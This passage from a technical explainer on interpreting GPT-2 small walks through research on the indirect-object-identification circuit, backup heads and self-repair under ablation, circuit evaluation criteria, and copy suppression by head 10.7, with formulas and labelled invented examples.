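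It was less clear what "position" meant. Adding words to the start of the sentence made no difference (3.56 before and 3.57 after), so the signal does not depend on distance from the beginning. Wang and colleagues suspected that it was the distance between the two occurrences of the name. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points instead to the name's position relative to "and". A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features, which are often easier to interpret. Applied to the attention output of layer 5, it produced features for a repeated name whose earlier occurrence came before "and", or after it. Replacing "and" with "alongside" degraded the model's performance, while making three other changes at once, with the repeated name kept on the same side of "and", preserved 93% of the average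 logit difference.

That result may help explain the induction heads' role. The word after the repeated name was "and" only if that name came first in the pair, so an induction head that merely copied the following word would supply enough information to tell whether the name came first or second. This would not explain the duplicate-token heads, which attend to the name itself, and Wang and colleagues left open how either kind of head encodes a position.

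In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found the next connection, from S-inhibition heads to name movers, in the model's weights. The composition score described earlier measures how much one head reads what another writes. Between whole heads in GPT-2 small, the score was mostly noise, and pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random ones. So the researchers split each head's matrices into 64 simple components, each of which can write in only one direction. One component of S-inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for its connection to name mover 9.9. The other S-inhibition heads showed a similar pattern.

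They then replaced the whole output of 8.10 with a vector along its strongest component and varied the vector's length and sign. The sign determined whether 9.9 avoided the first name or the second, regardless of which was the right answer. Components with no such connection to 9.9 had no comparable effect, nor did random heads. Because the researchers supplied the vector themselves, it contained nothing that 8.10 had read from the sentence, so a single number along one direction is enough to control which of the two places 9.9 avoids.

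### Repeating the other name

If the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, then repeating the right name as well should cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this prediction by inserting a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the part that introduces the two people and the part where John gives something away. As a control, they inserted the same kind of sentence about John.

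| Sentences | Mean logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the giver (John) | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the right answer (Mary) | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control tests whether the extra sentence hurt the model's performance simply by making the text longer. The model did slightly better with an additional "John" and much worse with an additional "Mary".

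The prediction is modest. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these sentences by trial and error, without knowing anything about heads. The result also counts against the simplest version of their account. Discarding repeated names would eliminate both names here and reduce the model to chance, yet it still ranked the right one higher in more than three quarters of cases. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", and the original analysis does not cover that case.

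### Some names are harder than others

The rule also implies that it should not matter which two names a sentence contains. The forum post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* tests this on all of the roughly 9 million sentences that the original names and templates can produce with the repeated name first. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 1.348% of them, and did so especially often when the giver was Lisa. With Lisa as the giver and Katie as the right answer, the logit difference averaged only 0.02, so the model had almost no preference. With Lisa as the giver and the other names as right answers, it averaged 1.82. The larger GPT-2 medium was wrong in only 0.044% of the same sentences, and its mistakes had no obvious pattern.

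An average over 100,000 sentences hides failures like these, and a test of the circuit, the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified, can hide them too. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran those heads with the outputs of all the others replaced by averages. The circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 99.5% of the sentences the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong, because the circuit mostly answered those correctly. So the account of name movers and S-inhibition heads describes how the model succeeds but leaves out most of what makes it fail.

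To find the missing part, Zhang and colleagues restored other heads at particular positions, making 63 additions in all. On new sentences, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's mistakes, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of a similar kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the mistakes. The researchers then traced the 137 mistakes that the extended circuit newly reproduced.

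Most of the 137 passed through the S-inhibition heads. Sending only the altered S-inhibition signal to the name movers' queries reproduced 120 of them. The object in the sentence, such as the bone in "gave a bone to", often contributed. When the added heads received information about a snack instead of the original object, 107 of the answers became correct. But 68 of those corrections disappeared when the researchers held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, so in these cases the object affected the answer through the S-inhibition heads. Nobody has established which property of the object matters.

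The keys, which Wang and colleagues had set aside, mattered too. Five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the right name, which changes the keys that later heads match against. Inserting the altered keys at the right name reproduced 35 of the 137 mistakes, while inserting altered keys elsewhere reproduced none. The altered S-inhibition signal could also reproduce at least 18 of those 35, so the two routes overlap. On these sentences, the name movers retrieved less from the right name and the negative name movers retrieved more from it. Both changes favoured the wrong answer, since negative name movers reduce the model's preference for the name they attend to.

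### The same heads in a question about colours

The IOI circuit would be of limited interest if it worked only on sentences about two people and a gift. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether GPT-2 medium uses the same heads for a different task. They first confirmed that this larger model completes the IOI sentences with the same kinds of heads. Then they gave it a solved example followed by a question about three coloured objects. For example, the text might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil. The model always answered with one of the three colours listed, but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time.

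Of the 32 heads that path patching identified as most important for this task, 25 (78%) also belonged to the IOI circuit. That share depends on the cutoff for importance, which here was the top 2% of heads at each stage. The overlap was much smaller for a task about choosing a plausible final year for a war, where only 3 of the 18 important components were also important for IOI.

In both tasks, duplicate-token and induction heads detect a repetition, and mover heads copy a word to the output. The step between differs, because the repetition marks a name to avoid in the IOI sentences, whereas the repeated word in the colour question, "pencil", points towards the answer. Three other heads, called content gatherers, pass this information to the mover heads. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention to the words of the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as choosing randomly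 among three colours. Blocking the same attention in three random heads left accuracy at 49.9%.

The model's inhibition heads were also active on the colour questions, but they spread their attention over all the colours and favoured none. Its negative mover head, 19.1, put most of its attention on the first token. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced three inhibition heads and 19.1 to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours, without changing what the heads write.

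| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention introduced no new mistakes. It is useful as a test of what the heads do, but not as a way to improve the model's performance, because the researchers had to know the right answer to pick out the wrong colours. For the negative head the result is nearly automatic, since a head that suppresses whatever it attends to will help when directed at the wrong answers. The inhibition heads are a better test because the IOI account predicts that they should help by changing where the mover heads attend. After the intervention, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

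The negative head in GPT-2 medium also differs from its counterparts in GPT-2 small. On the IOI sentences it attends only to the second mention of the giver, so it lowers the logit of "John". This helps the model choose the right name, and in path patching it was the most important head for the logit difference. It takes its queries from a mostly different set of heads than the ordinary mover heads do, which may explain why the two types attend to different names in the larger model. The label "negative" therefore describes only what a head writes, and whether the head helps depends on where it attends.

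Mover heads also don't always copy the word they attend to. Merullo and colleagues also traced how GPT-2 medium completes "The capital of France is". Several mover heads attended to the country and raised the logit of its capital. One of them, head 19.15, copies names in the IOI sentences. Early MLPs had already added information to the residual stream at "France", and the heads passed on that information instead of the country's name.

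## Removing heads when other heads compensate

When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers in GPT-2 small with averages, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%. If the name movers copy "Mary" to the output, removing them should have left the model with little basis for choosing between the names, but other heads took over. When the researchers repeated their path patching without the name movers, heads that had hardly affected the answer before were now its main source. They named the eight with the largest effects, excluding heads already assigned to other groups, backup name-mover heads.

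Before the removal, four of the eight heads attended to the correct name and copied it, much as name movers do. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one attended to the second "John".

### What a small effect means

Path patching holds every other head fixed, so it measures something close to a head's direct effect, which is what the head's own output adds to the logits. Removing a head from a running model measures its total effect, which also includes any changes this causes in later components.

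In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the two effects for each layer of a language model with 7 billion parameters, using prompts about facts. The total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers. One might expect it to be larger, since removing a component takes away its contribution and may also disrupt whatever depends on it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

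$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token. If researchers remove that contribution and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

A small total effect can therefore mean that a head contributes nothing, or that later components compensate for its removal. The 5% result shows that the model can do the task without the name movers, but it is consistent with the claim that they copy the name, since their direct effects were large.

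### How the choice of ablation changes the answer

Zero ablation can itself produce some of the compensation that researchers then observe. Just before it computes the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head whose output goes straight to the logits, Rushing and Nanda write the change as

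$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The rescaling makes up for more than half of the loss, although no other head or MLP has changed. Zero-ablating one last-layer head of Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's direct effect on that logit was positive. Rescaling affects a logit difference less, since a 2% increase adds only 0.07 to a difference of 3.56.

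Mean ablation changes the norm of the residual stream less. Wang and colleagues used a reference set of sentences with three unrelated names and averaged only over sentences from the same template, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.

Even a well-chosen average removes different amounts from different sentences. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure how much. Take a component whose output is a single number, $a$ on one sentence and $a'$ on the same sentence with the two names exchanged, and let $m$ be the midpoint between them. Replacing the output with $v$ amounts to a dose of

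$$\lambda = \frac{2(v-m)}{a-a'}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes its preference between the names, and −1 fully reverses that preference. The table uses invented outputs for two sentences, both with a midpoint of 3.

| Replacement value | Dose when the outputs are 5 and 1 | Dose when the outputs are 3.2 and 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Zero | −1.5 | −15 |
| An average of 3.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

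In the second sentence, replacing the output with the average makes the original preference two and a half times as strong. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for two real name movers, the median was close to 0 for both, so mean ablation removed the signal in the typical case. But it often overshot for head 9.6, where 40% of the sentence pairs fell outside the range from −1 to 1, compared with 8% for head 9.9.

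Resample ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on another text, adds more variation. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each test because results varied widely from one replacement to another.

It also matters whether researchers remove one head or several. Suppose a model has one name mover and one backup, with these invented results:

| Heads removed | Logit difference |
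|---|---|
| None | 3.5 |
| Name mover | 3.3 |
| Backup | 3.4 |
| Both | 1.0 |

Removing the name mover does 0.2 of damage if the backup is present and 2.4 if the backup has already been removed, so no single number describes the name mover's importance. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found the same kind of interaction in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times the damage expected from their separate effects.

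### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Compensation also makes it harder to judge whether a list of heads fully explains a behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three tests. In these tests, $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the proposed circuit, and $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when only the heads in $C$ work normally and averages replace the other heads' outputs.

Faithfulness asks whether the circuit performs like the model, so this gap should be small:

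$$|F(M)-F(C)|$$

Completeness asks whether they still perform alike after researchers remove the same heads from both. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score should be small:

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

Minimality asks whether the circuit needs each head $v$. For at least one set $K$ of the circuit's other heads, removing $v$ as well should make a large difference:

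$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

Wang and colleagues explain why all three are necessary using the example of a model with two identical paths, A and B, joined by OR, so either path is enough. Suppose the logit difference is 3 if at least one path works and 0 if neither does.

| Test | Values compared | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of A alone | model 3, circuit 3 | 0 |
| Completeness of A alone, after removing A | circuit 0, model 3 | 3 |
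| Completeness of A and B together, after removing A | circuit 3, model 3 | 0 |
| Minimality of a head in A, with B present | without the head 3, with it 3 | 0 |
| Minimality of a head in A, after removing B | without the head 0, with it 3 | 3 |

Path A alone is perfectly faithful but leaves out half of the mechanism, and only the completeness test detects the omission. The minimality test has to search for a suitable $K$ because every head in A looks unnecessary when B is present, as the last two rows show.

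The IOI circuit of 26 heads had a logit difference 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the performance. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, had a gap of only 0.1, so it would be preferred on faithfulness alone even though it is less complete.

Wang and colleagues could not try every possible $K$, so they sampled. Removing random sets of heads, or a whole class such as the name movers, gave small incompleteness scores for the full circuit but showed that the smaller one was incomplete. They then searched for sets with high scores by adding heads to $K$ one at a time, each time choosing the head that increased the score most. This produced scores of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. The sets mixed heads from different classes, including one with two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The circuit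 and the model differ only in the heads outside the circuit, so those heads must matter a lot once certain heads inside it are removed. The list of 26 is therefore incomplete, and Wang and colleagues did not explain what is missing.

The circuit did better on minimality, though some heads only just passed. Removing head 8.10 lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24 when the other three S-inhibition heads were already removed. For two of the backup heads, removal changed the logit difference by only 0.04, about 1% of the model's total, even after removing the best set of other heads the researchers reported for each.

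### Where the compensation comes from

Part of the compensation in the IOI task comes from the negative heads, which lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have already promoted. Without the name movers, they have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before the removal ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$). The head's share of the self-repair is

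$$\frac{y_c-x_c}{\sum_i (y_i-x_i)}$$

where the sum covers all the components after the name movers. If a negative head goes from −1.5 to −0.7 and all the changes add up to 2.0, its share is 0.8/2.0, or 40%, even though it still opposes the right answer. The two real negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, together accounted for 39%.

To check that the name movers were responsible, McDougall and colleagues replaced only the name movers' input to the negative heads, using values from sentences with three unrelated names. Head 10.7 had been attending mainly to the correct name. After the replacement, its attention to that name was on average only 0.08 higher than its attention to the first mention of the other name. For head 11.10, the difference was less than 0.001.

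The backup heads respond in the opposite way. In the intact model, a name mover's output makes them attend less to the name it has copied. Without the name movers, they attend more to that name and copy it themselves. When the researchers removed the part of the signal that directly raises the logit of "Mary", most backup heads contributed about as much as before. They must therefore be responding mainly to something else in the name movers' output, which McDougall and colleagues could not identify.

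Negative heads can also compensate for each other. If researchers remove head 10.7, a token it would have suppressed is still strongly predicted going into layer 11, where head 11.10 suppresses the token instead. Compensation can therefore hide the effect of a head that lowers a logit as well as one that raises it.

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text by removing single heads from models of several families and sizes. For many late-layer heads, later components made up for part of the loss, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. They roughly estimated that the rescaling of the residual stream alone made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

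Individual neurons in the MLPs accounted for another part of the compensation. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the neuron no longer has anything to counteract. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head made up for at least 10% of that head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons responsible differed between texts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most for a head on more than 16% of tokens.

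### Whether backup heads are really spare parts

Parts of a network that compensate for a removed component can already be active before the removal. When McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer from a language model, a later attention layer contributed more to the prediction, and several MLPs that had been opposing the prediction opposed it less. Wang and colleagues had guessed that GPT-2 developed backup heads because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, but the model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout.

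Rushing and Nanda found that GPT-2's backup heads sometimes move names on text other than the IOI sentences, with no heads removed. The backup heads also began moving names on the IOI sentences when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers read. Perhaps several heads can respond to the same cue, and the first to respond removes it. This would not apply to every kind of head, since Rushing and Nanda had the impression that nothing compensates for induction and previous-token heads.

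Ahmad and colleagues tested the idea of a spare part more directly by varying the strength of the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 instead of simply removing it. They measured how much ten heads in the last two layers contributed at each dose. Seven of them followed nearly a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $E$ is the head's contribution to the logit difference, $c$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is the slope. All seven slopes were negative, so the heads contributed more, or opposed the answer less, as the name movers' signal weakened. If a head switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Negative head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.13.

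Two of the other three heads barely responded. The third, negative head 11.10, responded nonlinearly, apparently because it was also reacting to 10.7. When the researchers controlled 10.7 along with the name movers, 11.10's response became nearly linear too.

The evidence for a straight line is limited. Ahmad and colleagues tested it on held-out doses that lay between the ones used to fit it, so other smooth curves might fit as well. When they left out the measurement at full strength, two of the heads no longer met their criteria. But their results count against a sudden switch, as do those of Gong and colleagues, who found that the eight backup heads were already adding 0.57 to the logit difference before the removal and added 1.68 afterwards.

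Ahmad and colleagues found similar lines for 68 of 81 small components, mostly single neurons, in four larger models that judged statements true or false. They conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, a fixed response already present in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation unlikely. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a line describes how strongly a component responds, and negative heads and backup heads still respond for different reasons.

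### Testing a head together with its backups

To find the heads that compensate for a known group, Gong and colleagues remove each candidate twice, once with the group present and once without it. They rank candidates by how much the effect grows:

$$\text{growth} = \text{effect without the group} - \text{effect with the group}$$

In the invented example above, the backup's effect grows from 0.1 to 2.3. The researchers measure effects on the probabilities of every possible next token, so they don't need to know the right answer.

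On the IOI sentences, this ranking placed a known backup head above another head 94% of the time. Among the compared methods that used only the intact model, the best did so 67% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because Wang and colleagues had also identified the backup heads by removing the name movers.

The controls are more persuasive evidence that the backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. Removing almost any important heads might make others matter more, so Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads. They kept the 16 groups that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much removing them damaged the answer and changed the output overall. When they removed these groups instead, the ranking placed backup heads above others only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

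Gong and colleagues also tested whether the model's answer depended on the heads they found. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference on their sentences from 2.57 to 2.29. They then removed the name movers again while fixing the outputs of other heads to their values in the intact model, so that those heads could not compensate.

| Heads held at their original outputs | Further loss in logit difference |
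|---|---|
| The eight known backup heads | 0.57 |
| The eight heads with the most growth | 0.90 |
| Eight random heads | 0.27 |

The result for random heads varied widely, with a spread of 0.37, so a single random group would have been a poor control.

If removing a head has little effect, a researcher can use the same approach and repeat the removal while holding later heads at their original outputs. If performance now drops sharply, those heads were compensating. If it still doesn't drop, the head probably does not write the answer directly, though it may work through the heads that the test held fixed. To test a previous-token head, for example, a researcher has to let the induction heads respond while holding their possible replacements fixed.

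Rushing and Nanda also recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the final rescaling constant. When Gong and colleagues held the rescaling constant throughout the model, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth, so most of their response was not a side effect of a shorter residual stream vector.

Choosing which heads to hold fixed is harder when nobody has mapped the circuit. Gong and colleagues compared their ranking of heads with measured compensation in 12 tests covering four kinds of heads. The ranking agreed with the measurements more often than not in 11 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the induction heads their method selected completed a circuit better than random heads did, but beat the next-strongest induction heads in only five. If removing a head and its known backups has little effect, the tester may therefore have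 missed another backup.

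## Explaining a head on ordinary text: copy suppression

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small looked harmful on two narrow tasks. In the sentences about Mary and John, it was one of the negative name movers. On repeated random tokens, it attended to the token that should come next, as an induction head does, but lowered that token's logit. Olsson and colleagues had seen such heads in other models, and McDougall and colleagues call them anti-induction heads. It would be odd for training to produce a head that only makes predictions worse. But on both tasks the right answer is always a token that already appears in the text. McDougall and colleagues studied the head on OpenWebText, a public recreation of the web pages GPT-2 was trained on, where copying an earlier token is often a mistake.

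### Three steps

Their answer is copy suppression, which they describe in three steps. In the earlier example, "All's fair in love and", the steps are:

1. Prior copying: earlier layers predict "love", a token that already appears in the text.
2. Attention: at "and", head 10.7 attends back to "love".
3. Suppression: the head lowers the logit of "love", so "war" becomes more likely.

The same steps explain both narrow results. By layer 10, name movers have already predicted "Mary", and on repeated random tokens, induction heads have already predicted the next token. In both cases, head 10.7 attends to the predicted token and lowers its logit, using no mechanism specific to either task.

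If this is right, heads that suppress the answer on one task should also suppress it on the other. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on both tasks. Among heads with positive scores on both, the scores were strongly correlated. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 scored highest on both tasks.

### The cases where the head helps most

To see whether the three steps describe ordinary text, the researchers removed the head by mean ablation and looked for the places where this hurt the model's predictions most. The top 5% of places accounted for half of the head's total benefit. They drew a sample from these and checked one condition for each step:

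| Step | Condition |
|---|---|
| Prior copying | a token from the text is among the ten most likely next tokens just before the head acts |
| Attention | that token is one of the two the head attends to most |
| Suppression | that token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most |

The model's prediction partway through was read with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding vectors to the residual stream at an earlier layer. All three conditions held in 80% of the sampled cases. In one case, a sentence about the passwords Adobe users had picked had reached "easy-to-guess Adobe", and the head suppressed a repeat of "Adobe" where the correct next word was "passwords".

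This sample contains only places where the head was useful, so it is weak evidence about what the head does elsewhere. For a more general answer, the researchers examined the weights.

### What the head writes

GPT-2's first MLP rewrites each token's vector so thoroughly that later layers hardly need the original. When McDougall and colleagues deleted the original vectors from the residual stream after that MLP, the model's average loss even fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. They therefore represented each token $t$ by the vector $m_t$ that the first MLP writes for it. If the head gives token $t$ all of its attention, its direct effect on the logit of token $w$ is, apart from the final rescaling,

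$$(m_t W_V W_O)\cdot u_w$$

A copy-suppression head should make this strongly negative when $w$ and $t$ are the same token. For 84.70% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten, out of about 50,000, that the head lowered most. For 98.86%, it was among the 5% lowered most. The copy score for name movers, described earlier, uses a similar calculation but only for names.

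Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "that" and "the". Copying these words just because they appeared earlier would do little to improve a model's predictions, so there may be no copying to suppress. Their unembedding vectors are also shorter than average, which would make any effect on their logits smaller.

The head behaves much the same way on real text, where positions hold more information than the identity of one token. When it gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases. Often the head suppressed another token most, and in 90% of those cases the two were closely related, differing for example in capitalisation, a plural ending or the form of a verb. After attending to "prisons", for instance, it suppressed "prison" more strongly than "prisons". So it seems to suppress a small group of related words.

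*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which also works from weights, reaches a similar conclusion about names. It classifies all three name movers as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing them. It also attributes many other relations to each of the five heads.

### Where the head attends

The second step requires the head to attend to a token because the model predicts it. A residual stream that strongly predicts token $p$ contains a large component along $u_p$. McDougall and colleagues therefore used $u_p$ as the query and compared its scores with every possible key:

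$$(u_p W_Q)\cdot(m_t W_K)$$

For 95.72% of predicted tokens $p$, the highest-scoring key in the whole vocabulary was the one for $p$ itself.

A simpler explanation to exclude is that this is a duplicate-token head, which might pass the same test. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into logits at the end, so the vector for predicting "love" is closely related to the vector for reading "love".

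The researchers checked this by replacing the query with the vector that represents the current token after the first MLP. If the head merely matched identical tokens, the matching key should rank high with this query. Instead, its median rank fell from 1st to between 64th and 79th, depending on the version of the vectors. Duplicate-token head 3.0 showed the opposite pattern, with a median rank of 2 when the query represented the current token and about 1,900 when it represented a predicted one. So head 10.7 responds much more to the token the model is predicting than to the current token.

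### Deleting everything except copy suppression

A head could pass both tests and still mostly do something else. To measure how much of the head's behaviour the three steps cover, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does and checked how much the model's predictions changed. Their method, copy-suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA), has two parts.

The QK part keeps the head's output from a few attended tokens and replaces the rest with averages. At each position, it keeps the 5% of preceding tokens ranked most likely to come next by the logit lens, which is five tokens out of 100.

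The OV part keeps only the portion of the output that directly suppresses the attended token. With $a_{ij}$ and $v_j$ as before, and $u_j$ for the unembedding vector of the token at position $j$, the head's contribution $a_{ij}v_j$ becomes

$$a_{ij}\,\frac{\min(0,\; v_j\cdot u_j)}{\lVert u_j\rVert^2}\,u_j$$

Suppose "love" has the unembedding vector (2, 1) and the head would write (−3, 1) if it gave "love" all of its attention. The dot product is −5 and the squared length of (2, 1) is 5, so the ablation keeps (−2, −1) and discards the remaining (−1, 2). If the dot product had been positive, the ablation would have discarded the whole vector. In the real model, the ablation reduces the head's output from many dimensions to one dimension per attended token.

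The researchers then compared the model's predictions before and after, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the intact model gives token $w$ the probability $\pi_w$ and the altered model gives it $\pi'_w$, the divergence is

$$D(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi') = \sum_w \pi_w \log\frac{\pi_w}{\pi'_w}$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. They averaged it over many positions in OpenWebText, once for CSPA and once for a mean ablation (MA) that removed the head's direct effect entirely. The share of the effect explained is

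$$1-\frac{\overline{D}_{\text{CSPA}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{MA}}}$$

The table gives invented probabilities for the end of "All's fair in love and". For simplicity, it treats all other tokens as one.

| Next token | Intact model | Direct effect removed | Only copy suppression kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| "war" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| "love" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| anything else | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

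Removing the direct effect gives a divergence of

$$0.6\log\tfrac{0.6}{0.4}+0.1\log\tfrac{0.1}{0.4}+0.3\log\tfrac{0.3}{0.2}\approx 0.226$$

The same calculation for the last column gives about 0.050, so copy suppression would explain 1 − 0.050/0.226, or 78%.

On real text, the results for head 10.7 were:

| What the ablation keeps | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| All of the output, but only from predicted tokens (QK part) | 95.2% |
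| Only the suppressing part of the output, from all tokens (OV part) | 81.1% |
| Only the suppressing part, and only from predicted tokens (both) | 76.9% |

Nearly all of the head's effect comes from the few tokens that the model already predicts as likely. Most of the unexplained 23.1% comes from simplifying what the head writes, perhaps partly because projecting onto "prisons" loses some of the suppression of "prison". Copy suppression explained a larger share of the head's effect, 88.1%, in the 1% of positions where removing the head changed the predictions most.

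### How to read the 76.9%

The figure covers only the head's direct effect on the logits. Removing that effect raised the model's loss by 0.0102, much more than the 0.0016 increase from removing the head's effect through later components. About half of that 0.0016 increase came through the other negative head, 11.10.

The share of the effect explained also depends on the measure. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in logits, which makes a partial explanation look more complete. In the invented example, the intact head lowers the logit of "love" by 1.79 relative to the other tokens, and the ablated head lowers it by 0.86. The ablated head preserves less than half of the change in the logit, but KL divergence gives 78% as the share explained.

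McDougall and colleagues also found that, measured by the loss, copy suppression recovered 82% of the head's average benefit to the model. When they compared only the size of the change at each position, ignoring whether the head had helped or hurt, it recovered 45%. The three steps therefore account for most of the head's average benefit but predict its effect on any given token much less well.

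Head 10.7's score of 76.9% should also be compared with other heads' scores rather than with zero. When the researchers applied the same ablations to other heads in the last three layers, they recovered more than 50% of the KL divergence for many of them. Head 10.7 still scored highest, but by a smaller margin than a comparison with zero would imply.

### The unexplained part of the query

The largest gap in the account is in the second step. The QK part of the ablation selects which tokens to keep but reuses the real head's attention weights for them. The ablation therefore shows that the head attends to predicted tokens, but not that it attends to them because they are predicted.

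In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues calculated the attention from the prediction itself. They recomputed the head's score for each earlier token using only the part of the residual stream along that token's unembedding vector, and left the head's output alone. This recovered 25% of the KL divergence, compared with 95.2% for the looser filter.

Many of the failures involved proper nouns and related words, so the researchers let the query also use the unembedding vectors of related tokens. They fitted two numbers for every token in the vocabulary, one to scale its attention score and one to shift it. This raised the figure to 61%, but the roughly 100,000 fitted numbers correct the derivation from the weights rather than follow from it. Of 6,000 positions, 57 still had a large error, and in 39 of those the head attended most to a capitalised word. This suggests that the head was still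 doing copy suppression in cases the simplified query missed, rather than an unrelated job.

Something else in the residual stream must help to direct the head's attention. In the IOI sentences, much of it comes from the name movers. Their output has a component along the unembedding vector for "Mary", which directly raises that logit, and a perpendicular component, which has no direct effect on it. The perpendicular component contributed slightly more to the head's bias toward attending to "Mary". On ordinary text, the two kinds of signal tended to matter in the same places, so they probably have a common cause, but McDougall and colleagues could not say what the perpendicular one represents.

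*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) splits all of GPT-2 small's weight matrices into simple components, each of which reads one direction and writes another. Its map of the IOI circuit links the output of S-inhibition head 8.6 to the queries of both the ordinary and the negative name movers. The negative heads may therefore receive information about which name to avoid, in addition to a prediction of the right one. The map alone does not show how much this link affects their attention.

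### Why lowering a likely token can help

The probabilities in the example also show when suppression pays. A language model's loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. With the head intact, "war" goes from 0.40 to 0.60, which reduces the loss by 0.41 if "war" is right. The saving is the same if some other token is right, because those probabilities also rise by half. But if the next word really is "love", its probability has dropped from 0.40 to 0.10 and the loss rises by 1.39. Suppression therefore helps on average only if "love" is right less than about 23% of the time:

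$$\frac{0.41}{0.41+1.39}\approx 0.23$$

Without the head, the model gives "love" a probability of 40%. If words given that probability came next 40% of the time, lowering it would make the model's predictions worse, so the head is useful only if earlier layers assign too much probability to copied words.

This is consistent with what McDougall and colleagues found when they measured each head's effect on calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. Most heads made GPT-2 small more overconfident, while head 10.7 stood out for making it less overconfident. They also write that removing the head would make the model underconfident, which contradicts this result and may be a slip. The head's net benefit is small, since it hurt the prediction at almost as many positions as it helped.

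McDougall and colleagues suggested that training might produce copy suppression to reduce overconfidence in general, to correct earlier heads that copy too readily, or to counteract a side effect of using one matrix for both reading and predicting tokens. The third reason cannot fully explain it, because they also found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, which use separate matrices. To test the second, they proposed checking whether copy suppression appears in training at the same time as copying.

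### Copying comes first

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested three Pythia models on the IOI task throughout training. The models got worse at it early on. At step 2,000, Pythia 160M gave the right name the higher probability in only 31.7% of sentences, below the 50% expected from guessing, although its predictions on general text improved throughout.

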